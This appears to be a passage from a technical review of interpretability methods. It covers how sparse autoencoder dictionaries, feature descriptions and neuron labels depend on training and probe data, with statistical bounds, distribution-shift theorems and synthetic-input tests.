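All these remedies still require someone to choose a corpus. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this by training the SAE on text that the model generates from only a beginning-of-text marker. They suspect that text unfamiliar to the model leads an SAE to learn features of the dataset rather than of the model, and that the model's own output should be familiar to it.

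The results are mixed. For Pythia 2.8B, SAEs trained on the model's own text shared 29% of their features between two seeds, compared with 13–22% for SAEs trained on three collections of instructions and answers. Training the same model's SAEs on text written by the smaller Pythia 1.4B gave 23%, so the benefit doesn't come simply from using machine-written text. For Pythia 1.4B, however, the model's own text did almost no better than two of the three instruction collections (71.5% against 71.4% and 71.3%).

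Training on self-generated text had no stability advantage over training on ordinary web text. In four of the five models tested, self-generated text gave fewer shared features than either of two web collections, the Pile and FineWeb. In GPT-2, it came second. Only 9–11% of features were shared in Llama 3.1 8B whichever text the team used, so that result is weak evidence about which text is best.

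The method did better on other measures. Cho and colleagues used the reconstructed activations for simple classification tasks, and their SAEs beat those trained on web text in 12 of 18 cases. They also counted "fake features", defined as those that fire on more than 10% of random token sequences. Training on self-generated text produced fewer of them in five of seven models. This test is narrow, since a feature that seldom fires on random tokens can still reflect a peculiarity of the training text.

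Researchers who generate the training text with a model still shape the data, because they decide how to start the text and how to sample it. In the Gemma 2B collection, the opening tokens of the generated texts covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary. Without a specific prompt, a model may also rarely write the kind of text that matters in use. A base model, for example, probably won't produce many harmful requests followed by refusals, so the resulting dictionary could miss refusal for the same reason the Pile dictionary did. The team didn't test the method on chat models.

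### Old dictionaries on fine-tuned models

Public dictionaries are often trained on base models, while most people use chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested how well these dictionaries carry over. They trained SAEs with 65,536 entries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text. They then changed the data and the model one at a time.

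Switching from general text to chats increased the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. The old dictionaries were about 9% worse than SAEs trained on chat models and chats. As in the smaller Qwen experiment, changing the text hurt performance more than changing the model. The Qwen2.5 dictionaries got only slightly worse with either change, which the team attributes to the base models having seen many conversations in training.

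An old dictionary can reconstruct a chat model's activations fairly well even though its features fire in different places. Galichin and colleagues ran the base and chat models on identical text and selected the tokens where their activations differed most, about 13–17% of the total. On those tokens, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both, which they call "feature drift". Some of this difference may come from features close to the cutoff, since these SAEs keep 100 active features per token and a small change in activations can swap one for another. To measure how much, researchers could add random noise to the base model's activations, matched in size to the difference between the two models, and count how many features change.

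Their refusal test on Gemma 2 2B gives clearer evidence that the changes are systematic. They chose the 64 features that most strongly favoured harmful over harmless instructions in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. The chat model's features reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.34 for the base model's features, and intervening with them also had a much stronger effect on refusals.

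Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing concepts instead of creating new ones. Their evidence for repurposing is stronger than their evidence against new concepts. Even with 64 features, a cosine similarity of 0.51 leaves about three-quarters of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The unexplained part could include something new, which a dictionary trained on a base model and general text would not contain. The smaller Qwen experiment complicates the question, because a dictionary trained on the base model contained a good refusal feature when the training text was chats.

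Drift can make a description in a public catalogue out of date even though the dictionary hasn't changed. A feature described from the base model's activations on web pages may fire on harmful requests in the chat model. Collecting new examples from the chat model would reveal this, and it takes far less compute than training a new dictionary.

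## What mathematics says about sampling error and distribution shift

A feature's label can be wrong because the probe dataset is too small or because it contains the wrong kind of data. A researcher can calculate in advance roughly how many examples a label needs, but collecting more of the wrong kind of data doesn't reduce the error it causes. Theorems about that error mostly show how large it can get.

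### How many examples a label needs

Yan and colleagues compare labelling to machine learning run in reverse, because it searches for a human label that matches a feature rather than a network that matches a human label. Both searches can overfit. Among 1,000 candidate concepts, some will match the feature better on the probe dataset than they do in general, and the search tends to pick those.

Take accuracy as the measure of agreement, meaning the share of inputs on which the feature and the concept are both on or both off. For a single concept and n randomly drawn examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin

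r = √( ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n ),

and the measured accuracy is further than r from the true accuracy with probability at most δ. To cover a whole list of concepts C, Yan and colleagues replace δ with δ/|C|. If each of 1,000 concepts has at most a 0.005% chance of a bad estimate, there is at most a 5% chance that any of them has one.

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 40,000 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.023. The chosen concept can be up to 0.046 worse than the best one on the list, because its own score may be 0.023 too high and the best concept's score 0.023 too low. Lengthening the list to a million concepts would raise the margin only to 0.030.

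Rare concepts are much harder. The margin for AUC (which Yan and colleagues call AUROC) is

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) ÷ 2ρ(1 − ρ)n ),

where ρ is the share of probe examples that contain the concept. If the concept occurs once in 1,000 examples, the margin is about 0.73. Since chance is 0.5, the guarantee is empty. Getting back to 0.023 would take about 10 million examples. The same formulas give these margins for a feature that is on for 5% of inputs:

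| Measure | Examples that count, out of 10,000 | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Precision | the 500 on which the feature is on | 0.10 |
| IoU | the 500 or so with the feature, the concept or both | 0.10 |
| Recall | the 10 with the concept | 0.73 |
| AUC | mainly limited by the 10 with the concept | 0.73 |

Accuracy's having the smallest margin isn't a good reason to use it for a feature that is usually off. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, the feature and the concept are each on for 5% of inputs and coincide on 3%. They match decently, with an IoU of 0.43 and an accuracy of 96%. A concept that never occurs would have an accuracy of 95%, which is only 0.01 lower. Since the margin for accuracy is 0.023, its guarantee doesn't rule out choosing the concept that never occurs. The guarantee for IoU does, because that concept has an IoU of zero and the margin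 is about 0.09.

These are worst-case margins, and actual errors are usually smaller. The bound also ignores any relationship between concepts, which the team lists as a limitation. In simulations with 1,000 concepts, the error in the chosen concept's score shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples.

### Resampling one dataset

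Yan and colleagues also propose a method, Bootstrap Explanation, that gives a feature a set of candidate concepts instead of one label. The researcher draws 100 new datasets from the probe dataset, each the same size as the original, and labels the feature on each one. The examples are drawn with replacement, so some appear several times in a new dataset and others not at all. The researcher then adds concepts to the set, starting with the most frequent label, until the set covers the labels from at least 95 of the 100 datasets, so a feature with a stable label gets only one concept.

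The team tried this on a ResNet-50 image classifier. CLIP-Dissect, the less stable of the two labelling methods they compared, produced odd candidate labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". But it also produced "birding" for a neuron where Network Dissection missed it, so a less stable method can still find something useful.

The method comes with a theorem about how likely the set is to contain the right concept. It requires the right concept to be on the list and to beat every other concept's true score by some amount Δ. Let p be the chance that a single run picks the wrong concept. If a set covers k of the K runs and still lacks the right concept, at least k runs went wrong. For independent runs, the chance that the set contains the right concept is therefore at least

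the sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of (K choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ⁱ.

The paper gives the upper limit as K − k − 1, which looks like a slip because the guarantee would then weaken as the set covers more runs. When the metric is accuracy, with 10,000 examples and 1,000 concepts, Δ must reach about 0.046 for the theory to give p = 5%.

Bootstrap runs aren't independent in the way this formula requires, because every resample comes from the same original dataset. If that dataset contains too few examples of the right concept, all 100 runs are likely to share the problem. The stated probability therefore doesn't follow, though the spread of labels is still a useful measure of noise.

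More basically, both results hold only if the probe examples are a random sample from the population the researcher cares about. Yan and colleagues define stability as consistency across different probe datasets, but resampling only simulates drawing other samples from the same source. The set for the invented corpus B, which has no text about bacteria, would contain only "names of computer viruses" however many times the researcher resampled.

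### From a 0.1% error to a 30% error

Suppose "names of bacteria" correctly predicts whether a feature fires on 99.9% of the passages in a probe dataset, and the other 0.1% are all about computer viruses. A security company then uses the model on text in which 30% of passages are like that 0.1% and the other 70% are like the probe dataset as a whole. The description's error rate is now

0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 30%.

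The network and the feature are unchanged. Ten thousand probe examples would contain only about ten failures, an error of 0.001, which is far smaller than the 0.023 margin for accuracy.

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a general version. Let P be the original distribution and A a region where the explanation does badly. The new distribution takes a share λ of its cases from A:

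P̃ = (1 − λ)P + λP(· | A).

Suppose the explanation's average loss is within ε₀ of the true function's on P and at least δ higher on A. Then its average loss on P̃ is at least λδ − ε₀ higher than the true function's. In the example, the true function is the feature itself, δ is 1, ε₀ is 0.001 and λ is 0.3, so the theorem gives an excess error of at least 29.9%.

Li writes about explanations of models that use tables of data to predict outcomes, such as which customers will leave a company. The proof requires only two functions and a bounded loss, so it also applies to a feature and its description.

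Li describes the shift needed to expose such an error as small. That is fair for a small rise in error, but a 30-point rise requires about 30% of the data to come from A. It is more worrying that A would then be about 300 times as common as in the probe dataset. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy on that dataset would have had little reason to study A.

The theorem shows that a description that is systematically wrong in some region will have a high error rate on some mixture of text, but not that deployment data will resemble that mixture. If researchers know the description's error rate on each kind of text and the mix of text in deployment, they can calculate the new error rate as a weighted average. This doesn't work for text missing from the probe dataset, because they have no measured error rate for it.

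Li's remedy is to generate many explanations and combine them. This can help, and the combined explanation "names of bacteria or computer viruses" would fix the example. But the theorem still applies if the combined explanation is systematically wrong in some other region.

### When activations move away from the dictionary

The reweighting theorem is about whether a description still predicts a fixed feature when the distribution shifts. With dictionary features, the dictionary itself may also no longer suit the activations. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this problem geometrically in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*.

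Activation vectors are large along some directions and small along others. To find the large ones, the team computes the matrix M, the average of hhᵀ over activation vectors h, and takes its r leading eigenvectors. The space they span is the *active subspace*. The dictionary has a corresponding subspace, spanned by the r main directions of its entries. If Π is the matrix that projects vectors onto a subspace, the *faithfulness gap* on new data is

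Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖,

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The gap is 0 if the two subspaces are identical and √(2r) if they are completely perpendicular.

The first proposition limits how far the active subspace can move when the data change:

‖Π_new − Π_old‖ ≤ (2/γ_old) ‖M_new − M_old‖.

Here γ_old is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues of M_old. If γ_old is small, a slight change in the data can change which directions count as active.

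The second proposition concerns what happens when one projects new activations onto the dictionary's subspace and discards the rest. Compared with the best possible subspace of the same size, the extra squared error lies between

(γ_new/2) Δ² and ((λ_max − λ_min)/2) Δ²,

where λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_new.

In a two-dimensional example with r = 1, suppose the new activations have an average squared length of 9 along their main direction and 1 across it. Projecting onto the main direction loses 1 out of 10. If the dictionary's main direction is 30 degrees off, projecting onto that direction loses 3, an extra loss of 2. The squared gap is 2 sin²(30°) = 0.5, and both bounds equal 4 × 0.5 = 2.

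However, an SAE doesn't project activations onto just a few directions. The dictionaries in this study have 32 entries per activation dimension, so the entries can point anywhere in the space. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that projection loss is only a stand-in for the error they care about.

They measured the gap for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B with r = 64. They also tested transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict an MLP block's output from its input. The new data were web text from after the models were trained, company financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts meant to provoke false answers. The table converts their gaps into overlaps, where 100% means the dictionary's subspace and the active subspace are the same.

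| Dictionary | Training text | Later web text | Financial filings | HaluEval | Two random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder | 73% | 70% | 25% | 22% | 8% |
| Pythia transcoder | 53% | 41% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-2 SAE | 26% | 26% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| Pythia SAE | 23% | 19% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

The transcoders fit the theory well. Their overlap is high on the training text and falls sharply on filings and HaluEval. The SAEs' overlap was only about a quarter even on the training text, so their low overlap on new data is weak evidence that the shift caused the misalignment. On filings and HaluEval, an SAE's main directions match the active subspace about as well as random directions would.

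### Rotating a dictionary onto new data

One way to address the gap is to adapt the dictionary to the new data. Lim and colleagues do this in two steps, using about 2,000 activation vectors from that data and no gradient-based training.

First, they rotate the dictionary's main subspace onto the new active subspace. Many rotations would do this, so they choose the one that keeps the entries closest to their old directions. Then they refit the entries so that the existing feature activations rebuild the new activation vectors as well as possible, penalizing entries that leave the new subspace or move far from the rotated dictionary. They don't change the encoder, which sets how strongly each feature fires.

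The adaptation took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. Retraining took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and about 4 hours for Pythia. The table shows how much the transcoder's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss, where 0 is ideal. The other methods include retraining on the new data and adding a second module, as in the work on boosting.

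| Model and new data | Old dictionary | Best rival method | Rotated and refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, later web text | 0.0281 | 0.0172 | 0.0167 |
| GPT-2, filings | 0.0201 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2, HaluEval | 0.0473 | 0.0105 | 0.0014 |
| Pythia, later web text | 0.0278 | 0.0264 | 0.0269 |
| Pythia, filings | 0.0300 | 0.0282 | 0.0230 |
| Pythia, HaluEval | 0.0354 | 0.0280 | 0.0276 |

The method did at least as well as methods that need much more computation in most cases, though some of the differences are tiny. The main comparisons have no error bars, and the trained baselines used a single seed. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, with a public SAE with 131,072 features, the loss change on HaluEval fell only from 0.0652 to 0.0602.

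Lim and colleagues also removed each prompt's 32 most important features and divided the resulting fall in the target word's score by the fall from removing every feature. On filings, this ratio rose from 1.03 to 1.62 for the GPT-2 transcoder. They count higher values as better, which makes sense up to 1. A value of 1.62 means that removing 32 features lowers the score more than removing all of them, so the remaining features must together lower the word's score. It isn't obvious that this makes the explanation more faithful.

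The evidence that the gap causes the trouble is mixed. For the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, rotation alone closed the gap completely, from 7.63 to 0, but the removal score worsened from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the score to 0.85. Doing both gave a gap of 1.59 and a score of 0.96. Rotation alone probably did badly in part because it confined the whole dictionary to 32 of the 768 dimensions. For GPT-2's SAEs, the rotation kept 512 dimensions, and rotation alone worked well on all three kinds of new data.

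The method also helped without any deliberate shift. On held-out text from the transcoders' own training collections, the removal score rose from 1.01 to 1.11 for GPT-2 and from 0.75 to 0.82 for Pythia. The gains on shifted data were larger, but part of that improvement probably comes from fitting the dictionary to a particular sample rather than correcting for a new kind of text.

### Does a rotated feature keep its old description?

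Whether the rotation affects a description's accuracy depends on whether the description is about the feature's inputs or its effects. The encoder doesn't change, so the feature fires on the same inputs with the same strength. A description based on top-activating examples therefore stays exactly as accurate as it was, which means rotation can't repair a wrong one. If a feature described as "bacterial species" fires on computer viruses in code, it will still do so after the rotation.

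The direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction changes, and with it the feature's apparent effect on the output. Lim and colleagues warn that keeping the activations the same doesn't guarantee that a feature's meaning or causal effect stays the same. In one of their examples, the next word should be "American". They measured how much more three features raised the scores of nationality words than those of unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the old dictionary and +1.39 with the adapted one. Someone using the old dictionary would have concluded that these features push the model away from nationality words.

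The team presents this as an improvement, and it may be one, but they picked the three features by their effect in the adapted dictionary. For a fairer test, they also chose three features for each of three concepts (nationalities, first names and professions) using only the old dictionary and its usual kind of text. On unseen HaluEval prompts, each feature's effect on its concept kept the same sign in 93–96% of cases, and the old and new effects correlated at 0.86–0.93.

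The descriptions of effects mostly held, at least for nine features clearly linked to a concept. A few effects changed sign, which matters to anyone planning to steer a model with those features, so it would be sensible to recheck the descriptions after any rotation.

Conversely, directions can stay much the same while activations change. For example, a dictionary for a two-dimensional space might have three entries of length 1, pointing right, up and along the diagonal between them. The vector (2, 1) is two steps right and one step up, but it is also one step right and √2 steps along the diagonal. Both versions are exact and use two features, so the dictionary alone doesn't determine whether the diagonal feature should fire.

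Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the data equally well but activates different features on some inputs. They found a similar effect when they trained standard SAEs on Pythia-160M with different random seeds. Matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 features active on each token were the same. Feature descriptions are based on activations, so two SAEs with similar directions could still have different descriptions.

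Nelson and colleagues also give conditions under which retraining would recover nearly the same directions and activations. Reconstruction must be accurate, features that fire together must be close to perpendicular, and the combinations in which features fire must be varied enough. They require near-perpendicularity only for combinations that arise from the data, since checking every possible combination would be impractical. The guarantee therefore holds only for one distribution of data, and new text may activate combinations that nobody has checked.

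### A test of whether a dictionary still fits

In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) works out what must be true of a dictionary that is optimal for its training text. The analysis uses the older kind of SAE objective, which penalizes total activation. In such a dictionary, for example, no feature fires only when another particular feature is active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction.

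For instance, suppose "dog" adds (1, 0) to the activations and "labrador" adds a further (0, 1), so that text about labradors sits at (1, 1). Using both features takes 1 + 1 = 2 units of activation. A single feature pointing along the diagonal gives the same reconstruction with √2, or about 1.41. Since labradors never appear without dogs, turning the "labrador" feature towards the diagonal and leaving "dog" off on labrador text uses less activation. The "dog" feature then fires only on dogs other than labradors. This is a known quirk of SAEs called feature absorption. A person reading the feature's top-activating examples might well describe it as "dogs" and not notice that it misses labradors.

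For a pair of features i and j at an angle θ, the condition is that

(largest activation of j while i is off) ÷ (average activation of j) ≥ 1 − cos θ.

The average is usually small because it includes all the tokens on which j doesn't fire, so one ordinary firing of j while i is off is often enough to pass.

Dorrell tested this on a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which has 24,576 features and was trained on OpenWebText. Each test used about 65,000 tokens. On OpenWebText, none of about 14 million feature pairs broke the condition. Dorrell also tested larger sets of features, and checked whether the reconstruction error contained patterns that an optimal dictionary would have absorbed into an existing feature. That last check gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means the SAE fails.

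| Text | Pairs that break the condition | Features that fail in larger sets (25 tested per dataset) | Ratio for the reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | none | none | 0.19–0.35 |
| English Wikipedia | none | none | 0.19–0.35 |
| French and German Wikipedia | some | none | 0.19–0.35 |
| Code | some | 2 (3 for Python alone) | 1.0–1.9 |

The ranges in the last column cover dictionaries of several sizes. The failure on code was borderline for the main SAE, with four features over the limit by 1–5%, and much clearer for a dictionary of only 768 features. The tests on larger sets also produce a score, and a score above 1 counts as a failure. The median score shows the same trend, at 0.19–0.26 on four English collections and about 0.6 on French and German.

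Dorrell got a similar pattern by keeping the text the same and applying the SAE to other layers of GPT-2. There were 146 bad pairs at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and three at layer 10. However, the pair test can miss even a very bad fit. At layer 7, where no pairs failed, the SAE left 0.30 of the variance unexplained, about twice the 0.14 at layer 8. At layer 10, where only three failed, the reconstruction was worse than a constant guess.

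The failing pairs show how a feature's description can depend on the text. One feature fires on islands and beaches, such as Sapelo Island, in OpenWebText, but in Python code it fires inside nested indentation, and only when a second feature is also active. That second feature responds to stray spaces in English prose and to indentation in code. A feature for foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", fires so widely on French Wikipedia that a grammar feature for words like "as" and "like" never fires without it. On OpenWebText, the grammar features in these pairs almost always fire without the foreign-word features.

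This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-2 treats beaches and indentation as related. An SAE feature fires whenever an activation vector lies far enough along the feature's direction, even if the vector is unlike any in training. "Islands and beaches" may be a good description on web text, and the firing on code may be a side effect of applying the dictionary to data it doesn't fit. To test this, someone could train a dictionary on code and check whether it contains the same direction.

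Dorrell's theory also gives a reason to expect large dictionaries to depend heavily on their training text. The training objective favours representing a token with one entry that points straight at it over using two that point elsewhere. Given enough entries, an optimal dictionary can therefore have a separate entry for every training example. Real dictionaries have far fewer entries than training tokens, but each increase in size allows more specialised entries. Consistent with this, Paulo and colleagues suspected that their larger dictionary had learned more features specific to its training data.

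Dorrell suggests using the conditions as a quick check before applying an SAE to new data, which requires no labels or descriptions. Failing the check is a good reason to distrust the dictionary on that text, but passing is much less informative because the conditions are necessary for an optimal dictionary, not sufficient. A feature that fires on bacteria in one corpus and on computer viruses in another could easily pass on both. The comparison between datasets also covered only features active on more than 0.5% of tokens, about 3,700 of the 24,576 on OpenWebText, so it probably excluded features for rare things, such as requests for dangerous information.

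## Tests with synthetic inputs and interventions

A collection of images contains only the combinations of things that happened to be photographed together. In the hypothetical X-ray case, cloudy lungs usually appear with one hospital's markings, so it is hard to tell from existing images which of the two a neuron detects. By editing images or generating new ones, researchers can show the network all four combinations: cloudy or clear lungs, each with and without the markings.

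| Test image | If the neuron detects cloudy lungs | If the neuron detects the markings |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy lungs with markings | Fires | Fires |
| Cloudy lungs without markings | Fires | Silent |
| Clear lungs with markings | Silent | Fires |
| Clear lungs without markings | Silent | Silent |

Synthetic probes, which are inputs made to test a feature, can also fill gaps in a corpus. A researcher who has only the invented corpus B, which never mentions bacteria, can write a sentence about salmonella and see whether the feature fires. But a person or program has to make these inputs, and their choices replace those of whoever collected the corpus.

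### Images optimised to excite a neuron

The oldest method, called activation maximisation or feature visualisation, needs no image dataset. A researcher starts from random noise, calculates how to change each pixel to make the neuron more active, adjusts the image slightly, and repeats this many times.

Unconstrained image optimisation often produces fine-grained patterns that mean nothing to a person, as *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes for concept directions. A common remedy is to transform the image at random after each step, which favours more natural-looking patterns. With this remedy, the optimised images for concepts such as pool tables and horses showed exaggerated versions of those concepts. But *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that such hand-designed constraints may introduce their own biases, since they build in the designer's idea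 of what an image should look like.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) examined how reliable optimised images are, first by building a network that produces misleading ones. They added a classifier that could tell photographs from optimised images with 99.5% accuracy, and a new neuron that used its output. When the classifier detected a photograph, the new neuron copied an existing neuron that responds to feathers. Otherwise, it copied one that responds to doughnuts. Its optimised image therefore showed a doughnut, although it responded to feathers in photographs. Doing this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

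Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so the team also checked an unmodified Inception-V1. Each neuron in its last layer stands for a known class. If the optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons in earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. The team scaled the similarity between activations so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Optimised images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class through the first two thirds of the network, and the score rose only in the last third. The optimised cat image therefore activates the cat neuron, but it seems to do so through different neurons in earlier layers than a photograph does.

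The team also proved a limit on what an optimised image can reveal. Suppose a researcher knows which images make a neuron most and least active, and how active it is on each. If they guess the midpoint of those two values for every other image, they will never be wrong by more than half the neuron's range. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error, because there is always another network with the same two extremes and different behaviour in between. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks are not arbitrary functions. But the argument applies to maxima however they are found, so top-activating examples from a corpus have much the same weakness.

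Ordinary photographs also seem to help people predict a network's responses better than synthetic images do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) reports an experiment in which people saw reference images for part of a network and then predicted how that part would respond to other images. They predicted more accurately with natural reference images than with optimised ones in all four conditions. With a single natural image they were right 73% of the time, and with more images this rose to 91%. Experts did no better than lay people.

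Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore but not to confirm, and always alongside examples from a dataset. This seems right because an optimised image can suggest something nobody thought to put in the probe dataset, but the suggestion still needs testing on inputs the network might actually receive.

### Optimised text

The same problem is worse for text. The artificial inputs that Baeumel and colleagues optimised for BERT's neurons were vectors that did not have to match a real word. The team tried to interpret each vector by finding the nearest word, but the average cosine similarity between the two was only 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For one neuron in the top layer, the nearest words included "castile" and "browser". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest word was not the one that activated the neuron most.

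These inputs lie so far from real words that their very high activations may reflect how the neuron responds outside its usual range more than what it is for. But when the team picked the neurons most active for a particular word and optimised one input for 250 to 450 of them together, the resulting vector tended to be close in meaning to real words.

Researchers can also require the optimised input to be readable. *ContextBench* (2025) compares methods that search for fluent text that strongly activates a chosen dictionary feature, measuring each activation against the highest one in a training corpus. In some examples, the search found specific text that strongly activated a feature when GPT-4o had been misled about what would activate it. Fluent text is a much more realistic input than an unconstrained vector, but it may still be rare in use.

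### Images generated from a description

Optimisation starts with a feature and looks for an input. One can also start with a description and ask an image generator to illustrate it. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a general test for descriptions of neurons in image networks:

1. Generate a set of images from the description, with a prompt such as "photo of a submarine".
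2. Record the neuron's activation on these images and on a control set of ordinary photographs.
3. Compare the two sets of activations.

They made the comparison in two ways. One was the AUC for telling generated images from control photographs by the neuron's activation. The other was the mean activation difference:

MAD = (average on generated images − average on control images) ÷ standard deviation on control images.

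The method depends on the network responding to generated images as it does to real ones. The team checked this with output neurons, whose correct descriptions are known. Across four networks, generated images of a class activated its neuron slightly more than photographs did, though the activations overlapped a lot. Correct descriptions had an average AUC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.44–0.49 for random ones. This is good evidence that the test can distinguish correct descriptions from unrelated ones, at least for everyday objects. It is less clear how well the test can distinguish correct descriptions from nearly correct ones.

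The benchmark exposed some bad descriptions. For hidden neurons in a ResNet50, two labelling methods had average AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96, while a third, MILAN, had an average of 0.44. MILAN produces phrases like "white areas" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues point out that an image generator has trouble illustrating such phrases, so the generator may be responsible for part of the low score.

A high score shows that the described thing is enough to activate the neuron, but not that it is the only thing that does. If the invented feature for bacteria and computer viruses had a counterpart in an image network, pictures of either would activate it far more than most control photographs, so a description naming only one of them would score close to 1. Researchers would discover that the description was incomplete only if they also tested a description naming the other.

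### Letting a language model suggest the next picture

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for other descriptions. The method starts with ten class names from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It uses the five classes whose photographs activate the neuron most and five random ones. A language model reads the list with its scores and proposes a new concept, an image generator makes five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also suggests a more general concept that covers the best ones.

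For one neuron, the starting list included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop found "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more. With a fixed list that lacked that word, researchers would have given the neuron a worse label without any sign that a better one existed. On average, about a quarter of the winning labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

On CoSy's test, LINE averaged an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the next-best method. However, both LINE and CoSy generate images with SDXL, so LINE might be finding concepts that suit SDXL's images rather than the neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried two checks for this.

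The first check ran LINE with FLUX instead of SDXL, the image generator that CoSy uses. LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. The second check used no generated images. A separate model judged how well each label fitted each photograph in a dataset, and the team correlated these judgements with the neuron's activations. The two versions of LINE did about equally well here, which suggests that some of LINE's advantage on CoSy came from using the same generator.

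The check on photographs also changes the ranking for networks trained to recognise scenes:

| Network trained on scenes | AUC on generated images: LINE / DnD | Correlation on photographs: LINE / DnD |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.051 / 0.064 |
| ResNet50 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.036 / 0.057 |

DnD, a rival method that describes cropped parts of the top-activating photographs, did clearly worse on generated images and better on real ones. Over all the networks, LINE came first on both measures, but its average correlation was only 0.047. An AUC of 0.95 on generated images is therefore weak evidence of how well a label accounts for a neuron's activations on ordinary photographs. The labels could still be correct despite the low correlations, because most concepts are rare in the dataset and the judging model is imperfect.

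The team also edited photographs to remove the labelled object and keep the rest of the scene, which comes closest to the X-ray test above. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the relevant neuron's activation to almost nothing. For the train neuron, this is much better evidence than a high overlap score that it responds to the train rather than the track and the countryside. Such edits would be a good way to test whether the "chair" neuron that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied responds to chairs, horses or thin legs. But the editing model sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible traces, which makes a change in activation hard to interpret.

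### Sentences written from a description

For language models, a second model can write the test sentences. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to write, from each description, five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. A description passed this *input test* if the feature's highest activation in each sentence was greater, on average, for the first five than for the second five.

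Unlike the standard detection score, which uses passages from a corpus, this test can cover text the corpus lacks. But it is easy to pass, because one strong response out of five can be enough and the instructions asked for inactive sentences that were completely unrelated to the description. A feature for one programming language could pass with the description "computer code" if one of the five sentences happened to use that language.

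*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a published description that failed a stricter test. Neuronpedia, a catalogue of features, described feature 1943 of a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions. A language model used this description to write a sentence about adding a class and a label to a button in an HTML template, but the feature did not fire on that sentence.

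He and colleagues' own description was about the Dart programming language and its core libraries. A sentence based on that description produced an activation of 135.5, well above the catalogue's stored maximum of 80.6. In a second case, GPT-5 described a feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence containing "checks", "signs" and "sends" scored 0, while one with invented film titles, such as "The Dog Hates Mondays", scored 12.4, about four times the stored maximum of 3.0.

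These two descriptions are too broad. Dart is a programming language, and "hates" is a third-person verb ending in "-s", but most sentences that fit the descriptions don't activate the feature. A grader could still give such a description a decent score if the activating passages were about code and the others were about football.

The two cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, but He and colleagues measured how often it happens. For two layers of each model, the table shows the percentage of texts written from a feature's description that triggered that feature.

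| Source of the descriptions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's default | 21 / 28 | 34 / 28 | 38 / 16 |
| Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | 39 / 49 | 54 / 47 | 35 / 19 |
| Neuronpedia with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 / 49 | 56 / 50 | 44 / 19 |
| SAEExplainer | 46 / 55 | 58 / 52 | 54 / 27 |

In every layer tested, most of the texts based on the default descriptions failed to trigger the feature. But for Gemma 2 9B, 63% and 70% of the same source's descriptions passed Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, which shows that the results depend heavily on the pass mark. Using stronger models to write the descriptions helped in most cases, so some of the failures come from how the descriptions were written rather than from the corpus.

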